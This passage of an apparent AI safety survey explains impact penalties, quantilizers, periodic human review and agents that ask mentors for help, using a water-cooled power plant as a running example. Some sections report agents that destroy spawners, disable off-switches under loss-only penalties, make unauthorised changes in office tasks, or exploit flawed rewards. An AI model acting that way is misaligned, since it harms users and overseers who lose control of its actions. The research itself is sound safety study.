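The grid worlds had only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Green patterns earn it nothing, but they are often fragile and in the way. The benchmark measures side effects by comparing where the green cells are at the end with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing.

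Agents trained only to earn points caused a lot of damage, and becoming more skilled did not make them much safer. Wainwright and Eckersley then tried penalizing the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state, except cells that were part of its task. This almost always reduced the agent's performance, and large penalties led to inaction. In levels with "spawners", which create new cells at random, the agent would destroy the spawners to stop them from changing the board, much as the earlier agent took the sushi away from the diner.

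AUP did better with a single auxiliary goal, without anyone telling the agent that green cells mattered. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) let an agent wander at random, trained a neural network to compress what it saw into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary goal's reward.

| Task | Side effects with AUP, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward with AUP |
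|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Slightly higher |
| Remove red patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 11% higher |

These results are encouraging because a penalty that made no reference to green cells protected many of them, sometimes without reducing performance on the task. But the results vary considerably. In a separate set of runs on the first task, just over half of the side effects remained under the same settings. On the second and third tasks, agents trained with the simple penalty on changed cells did less damage than AUP agents but earned less reward, and near spawners they usually earned none. Turner and colleagues tested most agents on the same levels used to train them, and side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels.

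### Do language-model agents have side effects?

In recent tests, AI agents with access to office software often changed things they were not asked to change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one, a user asks the agent to reply to a customer about an outage, and the company has a linked internal ticket about the same outage. An agent that also comments on the internal ticket has gone beyond the request.

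The agents made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. They did so in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, which an ordinary test would have counted as successes. Many of these cases involved ambiguous requests, such as one to forward an email when two fit the description, and the agent should have asked which one the user meant. On the 156 tasks without this ambiguity, the agents made unauthorised changes in 4.1% of successful runs.

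How often a model achieved the goal did not predict how often it made unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 achieved the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4. Developers have since released newer models, whose rates will differ.

These are ordinary side effects, not displaced harm, because no safety limit led the agents to make the extra changes. The benchmark also takes the opposite approach to an impact penalty by listing the changes the agent *may* make in each task and counting every other change as a violation. A list of permissions can protect things nobody thought to name, but only from actions the agent has no permission to take. If the plant's controller has permission to run the pump, the list doesn't protect the aquifer from pumping.

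Researchers have begun to try AUP-style penalties on language-model agents. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) report that one such penalty cut ethical violations in a text adventure game from 21.5% to 12.7% at a similar reward. However, their method needs a baseline action known to be safe.

### Staying close to the status quo

Dalrymple proposed an impact penalty for guaranteed safe AI in 2023, in an early plan for what became the British programme. The concern was that the easiest way to carry out a task might involve taking control of unrelated things. The plan would penalise a system according to how far the course of the world diverges from the status quo, meaning what would happen if no powerful AI system did anything.

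Dalrymple saw that this penalty may lead a system to take control of irrelevant things to make the world match a forecast, like the agent that would destroy spawners to keep the board still. Dalrymple's proposed solution was to make the world model deeply uncertain about human behaviour, so that it allows a wide range of human choices without assigning probabilities to them. The system would have to keep the *largest possible* divergence small, and Dalrymple argued that the best way to do this would be to leave people alone.

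Suppose the farmers near the plant might draw anything from 0 to 10 units of water a day. If the system forces them to draw 5, the divergence could be as large as 5, because they might otherwise have drawn 0 or 10. If it leaves them alone, the divergence is 0, because they draw what they would have drawn anyway. With a model that confidently predicted they would draw 5, forcing them to draw 5 would also give a divergence of 0, so the penalty would not discourage it.

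However, the argument works only if the system compares each choice the farmers might make with the same choice in the status quo. If it compares every possible present with every possible status quo, leaving the farmers alone gives a divergence of up to 10, because they might draw 10 now and 0 in the status quo. Forcing them to draw 5 then looks better. Matching the choices is also difficult once the system affects the farmers at all, for instance by lowering the price of electricity and so changing which crops are worth planting.

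One critic raised a similar problem in the online discussion of the plan. The critic argued that anything useful a powerful system does will have butterfly effects on the future, so the penalty has to allow those effects while still ruling out, say, a propaganda campaign. The critic could not see how the plan's definition of divergence would do both. Another critic pointed out that much of the mathematics was unfinished. Dalrymple agreed that the plan was closer to a research agenda than an engineering design, and gave it about a 30% chance of working in time.

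A third commenter suggested using a path-specific objective, which removes the incentive to control irrelevant variables instead of penalising change. The system scores each plan as if those variables had kept their status quo values. It gains nothing by controlling the farmers, because what they actually do doesn't affect its score. But the commenter noted that the system also has no incentive to keep those variables as they are. If the plant's controller scored its plans as though the aquifer stayed full, it would still pump water to cool the plant. Designers must also know which variables to treat this way, so they again need a list.

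The British programme's current thesis keeps the comparison with doing nothing but applies it to particular harms. One way to write the kind of cap that Ammann mentions is

P(harm if the system acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ ε.

Suppose the wells have a 10% chance of running dry in a drought, and the plant raises this to 13%. With ε at 1%, the plant violates the specification because it adds 3 percentage points, but it isn't blamed for the first 10%. This is a sensible way to separate a system's effects from bad luck. But somebody has to name dry wells as a harm before anyone can calculate either probability, so this kind of specification does not protect what nobody listed. It is also lenient where doing nothing is dangerous. If switching off a grid controller would almost certainly cause a blackout, almost any controller meets the cap on blackouts.

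### What the world model leaves out

An impact penalty can protect a variable that has no limit in the specification, but only if the world model includes that variable. The real state of the world is a pair (m, w), where m is everything in the model and w is everything else. The system calculates its penalty from m alone, so two actions with the same effect on m receive the same penalty, whatever they do to w.

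In the earlier example, emptying the aquifer gave a relative reachability penalty of 2/3. If the model leaves out the aquifer, full, half full and empty are the same state. Pumping then puts no state out of reach, so the penalty is zero.

Suppose the plant's specification limits river heat, and a penalty adds £5 a unit to the controller's costs for any other modelled harm to water supplies. The controller can pump groundwater for £1 a unit, use the chemical coolant for £3 or cut output for £5. The totals below include the damage to other people but not the penalty, which exists only in the controller's calculations.

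| What the world model contains | What the controller does | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither groundwater nor coolant waste | Pumps groundwater | £100 |
| Groundwater only | Uses coolant | £70 |
| Groundwater and coolant waste | Cuts output | £50 |

A penalty on change saves work compared with listing limits, because nobody has to write a clause for each variable in the model. This matters most when the model has many variables. For example, the self-driving car's model already includes the queue of traffic behind it, so a penalty could cover the delay even if nobody had thought of it.

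But the penalty also acts like a limit on everything in the model, so it can shift harm onto quantities outside the model. In the middle row, the controller uses coolant only because the penalty discourages pumping. If the coolant did enough damage, the penalty would make the overall outcome worse, as a limit on groundwater would.

The model has to include the pump because the controller operates it, but penalizing changes to the pump probably won't help much. Both measures penalize changes only lightly when the system can easily reverse them, and a pump is easy to switch off. The irreversible change is the fall in the water table, which the model doesn't include.

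The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to cover only what bears on the specification, so it does not close this gap. A penalty on changes to the modelled state is well defined however little that state contains, and therefore gives the modeller no reason to add an aquifer to the model.

A system could instead use its own observations to learn what to protect, as the AUP agent did in SafeLife. If the plant had cameras on the neighbouring farms, an auxiliary goal learned from the images might depend on green fields, even if no modeller had described them. That would protect more than a hand-built model, but only within view of the sensors. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent's auxiliary goals may not reflect its more distant effects. To prove anything about such a penalty, a verifier would also need a world model that predicts the camera images, so the model would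 have to include the farms.

### Which changes count most?

A variable that is in the model may still get too little protection. Relative reachability counts states equally, so the penalty depends on how finely the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose the model gives the aquifer three levels and a rubber seal in the pump ten levels of wear, and neither the depletion nor the wear can be reversed. Emptying the aquifer puts two thirds of all states out of reach, while wearing out the seal puts nine tenths out of reach. The penalty would therefore be larger for ruining the seal than for ruining the village's water supply.

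Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps based on human feedback. This would help, but the people giving feedback would have to recognise that the aquifer matters, which is much the same task as listing it. AUP has a similar weakness if few of its auxiliary goals depend on water.

### How much usefulness does the penalty cost?

Too strong a penalty stops the system from doing its job. In the grid worlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The fraction in the AUP formula was then exactly 1, so the agent earned 1 − λ for finishing, and with λ above 1 it never finished. In SafeLife, agents with a large enough λ stopped moving.

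Penalties also discourage good changes. One task Dalrymple had in mind was supplying clean water. If the system succeeded, people would be healthier, and a penalty on all divergence from the status quo would apply to that improvement. Penalising only losses, as relative reachability does, avoids this but lets the system disable its off-switch.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to the harm it does. A penalty of £5 a unit on pumping works well if each unit does £9 of damage. If each unit did only £3 of damage, the same penalty would raise the total cost, as a ban on pumping would. To set the penalty correctly, someone has to know what the groundwater is worth to the people who use it.

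Turner and colleagues suggest that designers could start with a strong penalty and reduce it until the system becomes useful. This is safer than starting with a weak one, but the outcome depends on who judges usefulness. At any penalty above £4 a unit, the plant cuts its output and leaves the aquifer alone. An owner who judges the controller by output would keep lowering the penalty until it fell below £4 and the controller started pumping again.

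## Does limiting optimisation limit harms nobody modelled?

An impact penalty protects the aquifer only if the aquifer is in the world model. Limiting how hard a system searches for the best plan avoids this weakness, because a controller can't use a substitute it never finds, whether or not anyone has modelled the harm.

Suppose the plant's controller randomly samples plans that keep heat out of the river and carries out the most profitable one. One plan in a thousand uses an obscure, harmful substitute, and these plans are the most profitable. If the controller samples N plans, it chooses one of these with probability 1 − 0.999^N. That is about 1% for 10 plans, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000.

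A weak search gives much less protection against obvious substitutes. If half of the plans involve pumping groundwater and these earn the most, a controller that looks at only ten plans at random will find one of them 99.9% of the time. Power companies likewise thought of tall smokestacks without a powerful search.

### Targets that a system can finish

Dalrymple and colleagues exclude unbounded scores so that a system can satisfy its specification completely, but a bounded score can also have no attainable maximum. Suppose the plant must keep its cooling running through a drought, and each well has an independent 10% chance of failing. With n wells, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.1^n, or 90% for one well, 99% for two and 99.9% for three. Each extra well raises this probability, but it never reaches 1, so a controller that maximises only this probability will keep drilling.

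Dalrymple's 2023 plan would cap the score at a reasonable probability of success, such as 98%. Two wells reach that cap, so a third adds nothing to the score. Dalrymple's reason for the cap is that in an uncertain world, a system can always make success slightly more likely by gaining more power. The plan would also score the whole course of events, including the system's own actions, because a score based only on the outcome could justify any means of reaching it.

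Capping optimisation makes a system somewhat less reliable. A system that completes each task with 98% probability has only about an even chance of completing 34 independent tasks in a row. That would be far too unreliable for a hospital's electricity supply.

Developers could cap the task objective too. With heat banned from the river, the plant earns £4 for each unit it cools with groundwater, so cooling ten units earns £40 and does £90 of damage. If the owner asked for only £20, cooling five units would be enough and would do £45 of damage. But cooling all ten also meets the target, and the capped objective does not favour five over ten. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises a more serious version of this problem. A system that needs only a good enough result might build another system that maximises, because that is a very effective way to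 get that result.

### Systems that expire

A time limit can prompt a fresh check of the system, and it also means that gaining power helps the system only if the benefit comes quickly. Dalrymple's plan includes a shutdown timer, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware that provably stops working after a set time.

Suppose the plant has no well and drilling one costs £600. A well would earn the plant £40 a day more than cutting output, so it would pay for itself in 15 days. A controller that counts only the profit from a seven-day licence won't drill, whereas one with a thirty-day licence will. But the shorter licence won't prevent drilling if the controller expects people to renew it and counts the later profits.

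Short licences also discourage good investments. If a cleaner process costs £1,000 to install and saves £25 a day compared with cutting output, it takes 40 days to pay off, so neither controller will install it.

### Choosing from what people already do

Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit optimisation that does provide a guarantee about unmodelled harm. MIRI describes the method, called a quantilizer, as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. It works as follows:

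1. Designers choose a base distribution that they trust. This gives each plan a a probability p(a), such as how likely a human operator would be to use it.
2. The system ranks the plans by its task objective.
3. It keeps the best fraction q of the base distribution and picks a plan from that fraction at random, in proportion to p(a).

Discarding the other plans makes each remaining one 1/q times as likely as before. The system therefore chooses plan a with a probability Q(a) that is at most p(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a does to anything at all, with c(a) never negative. The expected harm, which is the average weighted by probability, satisfies

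Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a).

If plans from the base distribution do £2 of harm on average and q is 0.1, the quantilizer does at most £20 of harm on average. The proof's only assumption about the harm is that it is never negative, so the bound covers harm to an aquifer that nobody has modelled. The bound also holds if the system ranks the plans wrongly.

Suppose operators are equally likely to use any of 100 plans, which earn £1, £2 and so on up to £100. Unknown to anyone, the most profitable plan does £200 of damage to groundwater, and the others do none.

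| How the system chooses | Average profit | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the operators | £50.50 | £2 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.5 | £75.50 | £4 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | £95.50 | £20 |
| Maximises profit | £100 | £200 |

With q at 0.1, the system gives up £4.50 of profit to avoid £180 of harm. But designers who don't know about the harm can't tell which value of q is best.

No other method with the same guarantee as a quantilizer scores higher. If a method chose some plan more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, a harm confined to that plan would break the bound. The highest-scoring method therefore gives the best plans as much probability as the bound allows, as a quantilizer does. A quantilizer is also unlikely to build a maximiser if people rarely do so.

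### Five choices in a row

The bound gets much weaker when a quantilizer makes several choices. Suppose the plant has five wells, and the controller sets each one separately by choosing from the best tenth of settings. Each choice can make a setting 10 times as likely, so a particular combination of five settings can become 10⁵, or 100,000, times as likely.

This can matter a lot when harm depends on a combination of settings. Suppose the aquifer collapses only if all five wells run at settings in their most profitable tenth. Operators who set the wells independently would cause a collapse once in 100,000 times. If a collapse costs £200,000, their expected harm is £2. The quantilizer always chooses each well's setting from the top tenth, so it causes a collapse every time.

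The controller can avoid this by choosing from the best tenth of complete five-well plans, which keeps the bound at £20 but reduces profit. If each well's settings earn amounts spread evenly between £0 and £10, choosing each well's settings separately earns £47.50 on average, choosing a complete plan earns about £36, and copying the operators earns £25.

If the harms from the wells add up, choosing separately for each well is fine, because multiplying the harm at each well by ten multiplies the total by ten. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to repeated decisions using a similar assumption of independent harms, and shows that a computer can find the right strategy efficiently. An aquifer with a tipping point doesn't satisfy that assumption.

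### What the base distribution must be like

A quantilizer is only as safe as the behaviour it starts from, and people displace harm too. If every human operator responds to the river limit by pumping groundwater, a quantilizer based on those operators will also pump.

Designers could use records from before the limit, when nobody had a reason to pump. But the controller must still respect the limit, and few of the old plans may do so. If only a fifth of them kept heat out of the river, discarding the rest makes each remaining plan five times as likely. Choosing from the best tenth of these makes each plan in that tenth another ten times as likely, so the bound on harm rises from £20 to £100. A strict limit therefore weakens the guarantee in the same way as a small q, because both narrow the set of plans.

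The guarantee also limits harm only to a multiple of the base harm. Nobody can calculate the £2 of base harm if nobody measures groundwater, and records of past choices may not reveal it. A plan that operators use once in a million times and that does £2 million of damage is enough to produce the whole £2 average, but a record of 1,000 past choices has only about a 0.1% chance of including it.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that hidden benefits weaken the guarantee further. Suppose some plans refill the aquifer, a benefit worth up to £10, and the base distribution's hidden effects average a net loss of £2. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 might select the harmful plans and discard the helpful ones, so its expected loss could reach (2 + 0.9 × 10)/0.1 = £110. If hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only copying the base distribution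 has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. The reward for a hopping robot measured how far it leaned forward instead of how far it travelled. Agents trained to maximise the reward learned to exploit it, and quantilizers did better than these agents at all three intended tasks. But a quantilizer clearly beat simple imitation of human demonstrations only on the hopping task, and only with a q of 0.01. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at playing pinball, even though pinball was the only task where the theory gave them a guarantee. The evidence for avoiding full optimisation is therefore better than the evidence for quantilizing instead of imitating.

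*When to use quantilization* concludes that the method suits tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough, and where people put everything important into either the objective or the demonstrations. The second condition is hard to meet for a harm nobody knows about, although careful operators may avoid such a harm without realising it.

### Correcting the system as it goes

People can also review a system regularly and change its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a version in which people see the complete state of the world at fixed intervals of length δ. At each review, they give the system a new proxy, keep the old one or switch the system off.

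Reviews alone cannot guarantee that a system leaves people better off. In Proposition 3, a system raises a rewarded attribute at a tiny rate ε while lowering an unmentioned one at a rate of 1/ε. However soon the next review comes, people can be worse off by then if ε is small enough. The best result they can guarantee is therefore no gain, which they get by switching the system off immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then assume an "efficient" robot, one that does not destroy resources. An efficient content recommender may still reduce diversity, but only as far as necessary to raise something its proxy rewards. A capped target can undermine this assumption, because a controller that can meet its target with two wells may score just as well by drilling twenty.

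Theorem 3 applies to an efficient system when people reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity and the proxy treats the others as fixed at their current values. Near the current state, any gain in the proxy is then also a gain in real utility. Proposition 4 adds a limit on how fast the state changes. If the rate stays below v, the state moves less than vδ in the time δ between reviews. People are sure to benefit if every state within that distance lies inside the region where Theorem 3 holds.

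Suppose the recommender again starts with ad revenue and engagement quality at 7, diversity and well-being at 1, and a utility of 16. People now reward diversity and well-being, and the system raises each by 0.5 a day, taking resources equally from the other two. After eight days, all four attributes are at 5 and utility is 20, the highest possible. Daily reviewers can stop the system there. If nobody intervenes, utility falls back to 16 by day 12 and soon settles at 14.1. People who review only once a fortnight would be worse off than when they started.

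This guarantee slows the system down. A controller that can change a data centre's cooling within an hour needs either very frequent reviews or a limit on how fast it can act. Such a limit would be a serious loss for a system whose main advantage is reacting quickly.

As with changing the proxy in rounds, people must also know how sensitive every attribute is, so they won't protect groundwater that nobody measures.

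People can notice a harm too late to prevent more of it. Suppose the plant buries used coolant 250 metres from the village wells, and the coolant moves through the ground at 50 metres a year. Reviewers who check the water every month would find it clean for five years. If they stopped the plant when the coolant reached the wells, another five years' worth would still be moving towards them.

Measurement error can hide gradual harm. If the water table falls by 5 centimetres a month and the gauge is accurate only to within 10 centimetres, each reading may look much like the last, but after five years the water is 3 metres lower. Reviewers can catch this by comparing each reading with the first one as well as the previous one.

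### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Some researchers have designed agents that ask a person for help before they act. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent with a mentor who can choose actions on its behalf:

1. The agent gives each of many possible world models a probability, and updates these as it learns.
2. It takes the most probable models until they account for more than a fraction β of the total probability.
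3. It looks for the strategy with the best expected reward under whichever of these models is worst for that strategy.
4. It hands over to the mentor if every strategy's worst case is zero reward. It may also do so if the mentor seems likely to earn much more.

Suppose an event E has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, except through an action the mentor chooses, is at least

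1 − (1 − β)/(cw).

Here w is the probability the agent initially gives to the true world model. A second model is identical to the true one until E happens, after which its reward is zero forever, and c is that model's initial probability divided by w. No evidence can distinguish the two models until E happens, so a large enough β keeps the second one under consideration. Causing E then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent either avoids it or lets the mentor decide. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999999.

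This works without anyone having to describe E. For the plant, E could be drawing more water from the aquifer than anyone has drawn before. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, the agent learns to take the more rewarding one more often.

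The guarantee depends on demanding assumptions. The true world model must be among those the agent considers, and a program with limited computing power must be able to tell from the agent's record of actions and observations whether E has happened. In general, nobody can compute what this agent would do, although simpler approximations may be possible.

It also protects only against unprecedented events, so it won't stop the agent from pumping the way the mentor already does. It can prevent welcome unprecedented events too, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably wouldn't be the first to try a cleaner process, even one that would solve the plant's heat problem.

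Having the mentor act is safer than having the mentor approve the agent's plans. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent algorithm with a stronger performance guarantee. The guarantee compares the agent with a mentor who starts where the agent started, so the agent's earlier irreversible mistakes count against it. A weaker guarantee would only require the agent to match the mentor from its current state onward. An agent that has already emptied the aquifer could do that easily, because the mentor would have to work with an empty aquifer too.

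Their agent considers an action and looks for earlier situations in which the mentor chose it. If none is close enough to the present one, it asks for help. Over time, the average shortfall in reward compared with the mentor falls towards zero, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks. The proof relies on an assumption called local generalisation:

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′).

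Here μ(s, a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe after taking action a in situation s, π(s) is the mentor's action there, and L is a constant. In other words, advice from a similar situation must be almost as safe as fresh advice.

The agent may need a lot of help before it becomes self-sufficient. The bound on its requests for help over T steps grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. For a million steps, ignoring constants, the bound is about 32,000 requests with one dimension and 530,000 with ten.

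An unmodelled harm can also prevent the agent from noticing that it needs help. If the plant's description of its situation leaves out the water table, a day with a nearly empty aquifer looks the same as a day with a full one, so the agent treats the situation as familiar and keeps pumping. Local generalisation fails here because advice that was safe when the aquifer was full is unsafe when it is nearly empty.

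Help may also be scarce when many systems need it at once. Requests for help can become rare on average and still arrive together, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent decline to act when a situation looks too unfamiliar. The agent learns to perform well if situations keep coming from a fixed distribution, but no algorithm can guarantee good performance if every situation is far from what it knows. The approach also needs a safe way to do nothing. A plant may be able to shut down without hurting anyone, but a robotaxi that stops in front of an ambulance can hurt the patient by delaying it.
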